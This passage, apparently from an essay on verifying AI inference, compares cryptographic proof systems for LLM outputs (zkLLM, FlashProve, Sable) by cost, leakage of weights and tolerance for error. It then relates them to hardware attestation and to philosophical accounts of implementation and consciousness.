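5. Further steps reduce the check of this total to a few values, and the provider shows that they agree with its commitments.

The time needed to produce a proof has fallen quickly. The first row of the table is for zkLLM, a 2024 system. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a faster system and gives figures for FlashProve, which Anthropic developed.

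| System | Model | Text covered | Proving time on one GPU | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights, 16.2 billion used per token | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 223 s | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion weights | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | no |

Sable's proof costs 6.4 cents, takes about 50 times as long to generate as the reply, and takes up 135 MiB. One processor core can check it in 19 seconds. Solberg calculates that a false claim would get through with a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁰³, under an idealised model of the hash function. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve avoids this problem, but by default each of its proofs checks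 only one token, and it does not check random sampling.

Both systems prove a statement about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because exact equations cannot allow for rounding that varies from run to run. In one test, Sable's version gave the same most likely token as the ordinary 16-bit model at 86.3 per cent of positions, so the service has to run the whole-number version for its customers too. Song's system, FlashProve-Next, instead lets the service run normally and checks a random sample of the calculation, with an allowance for rounding. In its default setting, a provider could get just under half of the calculation wrong and still pass. If that limit were lowered to a tenth, a proof would take about 6.6 times as much work. The largest complete result in Song's summary took 450 seconds, for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

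*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider commits to the whole record but reveals only the values along one path through the network. A customer can check these values in 12 milliseconds. zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 7 billion weights and 2.4 seconds to check it. The path check is faster, but it reveals some of the weights and can miss errors off the path.

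A commitment also does not identify a model by name. If the weights are public, anyone can calculate their code and compare it with the company's. If the weights are secret, the customer learns that the reply came from whatever weights the company committed to, and needs an auditor to confirm that these are, for example, the ones a safety team tested.

### The process behind a valid record

A valid proof shows that a record of the specified calculation exists and ends in the given reply. As Song says, the proof is "not about which GPU executed what". The equations relate values to one another and do not specify when, where or how they were calculated. The states 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 could come from the parity circuit, from the low digit of the four-state counter, or from a person with a pencil. In Sable, for example, the record for a long text does not fit into the computer's memory, so the prover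 recalculates parts of it as it goes. The values in the proof therefore need not come from the run that produced the reply.

This hardly matters to a customer who wants the right model's answer, since somebody had to do the specified calculation and pay for it, but it does matter for implementation as Chalmers defines it. The proof covers one run, while his strong conditionals also cover what the same device would have done with other inputs and from other states. Attestation is better evidence for those conditionals because it identifies a particular chip and the program loaded on it. An engineer can infer from the program what would have happened with another prompt, provided the chip is not one of the few that silently miscalculate.

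Neither check measures the chip's causal structure, on which consciousness depends according to integrated information theory (IIT). Two processors with different circuits could both carry valid attestations for the same program and produce the same proof, yet have different amounts of consciousness according to IIT. An attestation could be more useful to someone who thinks that running the right program is enough for a mind, but they would still need to know that the processor implements its instructions and that the program is the right one.
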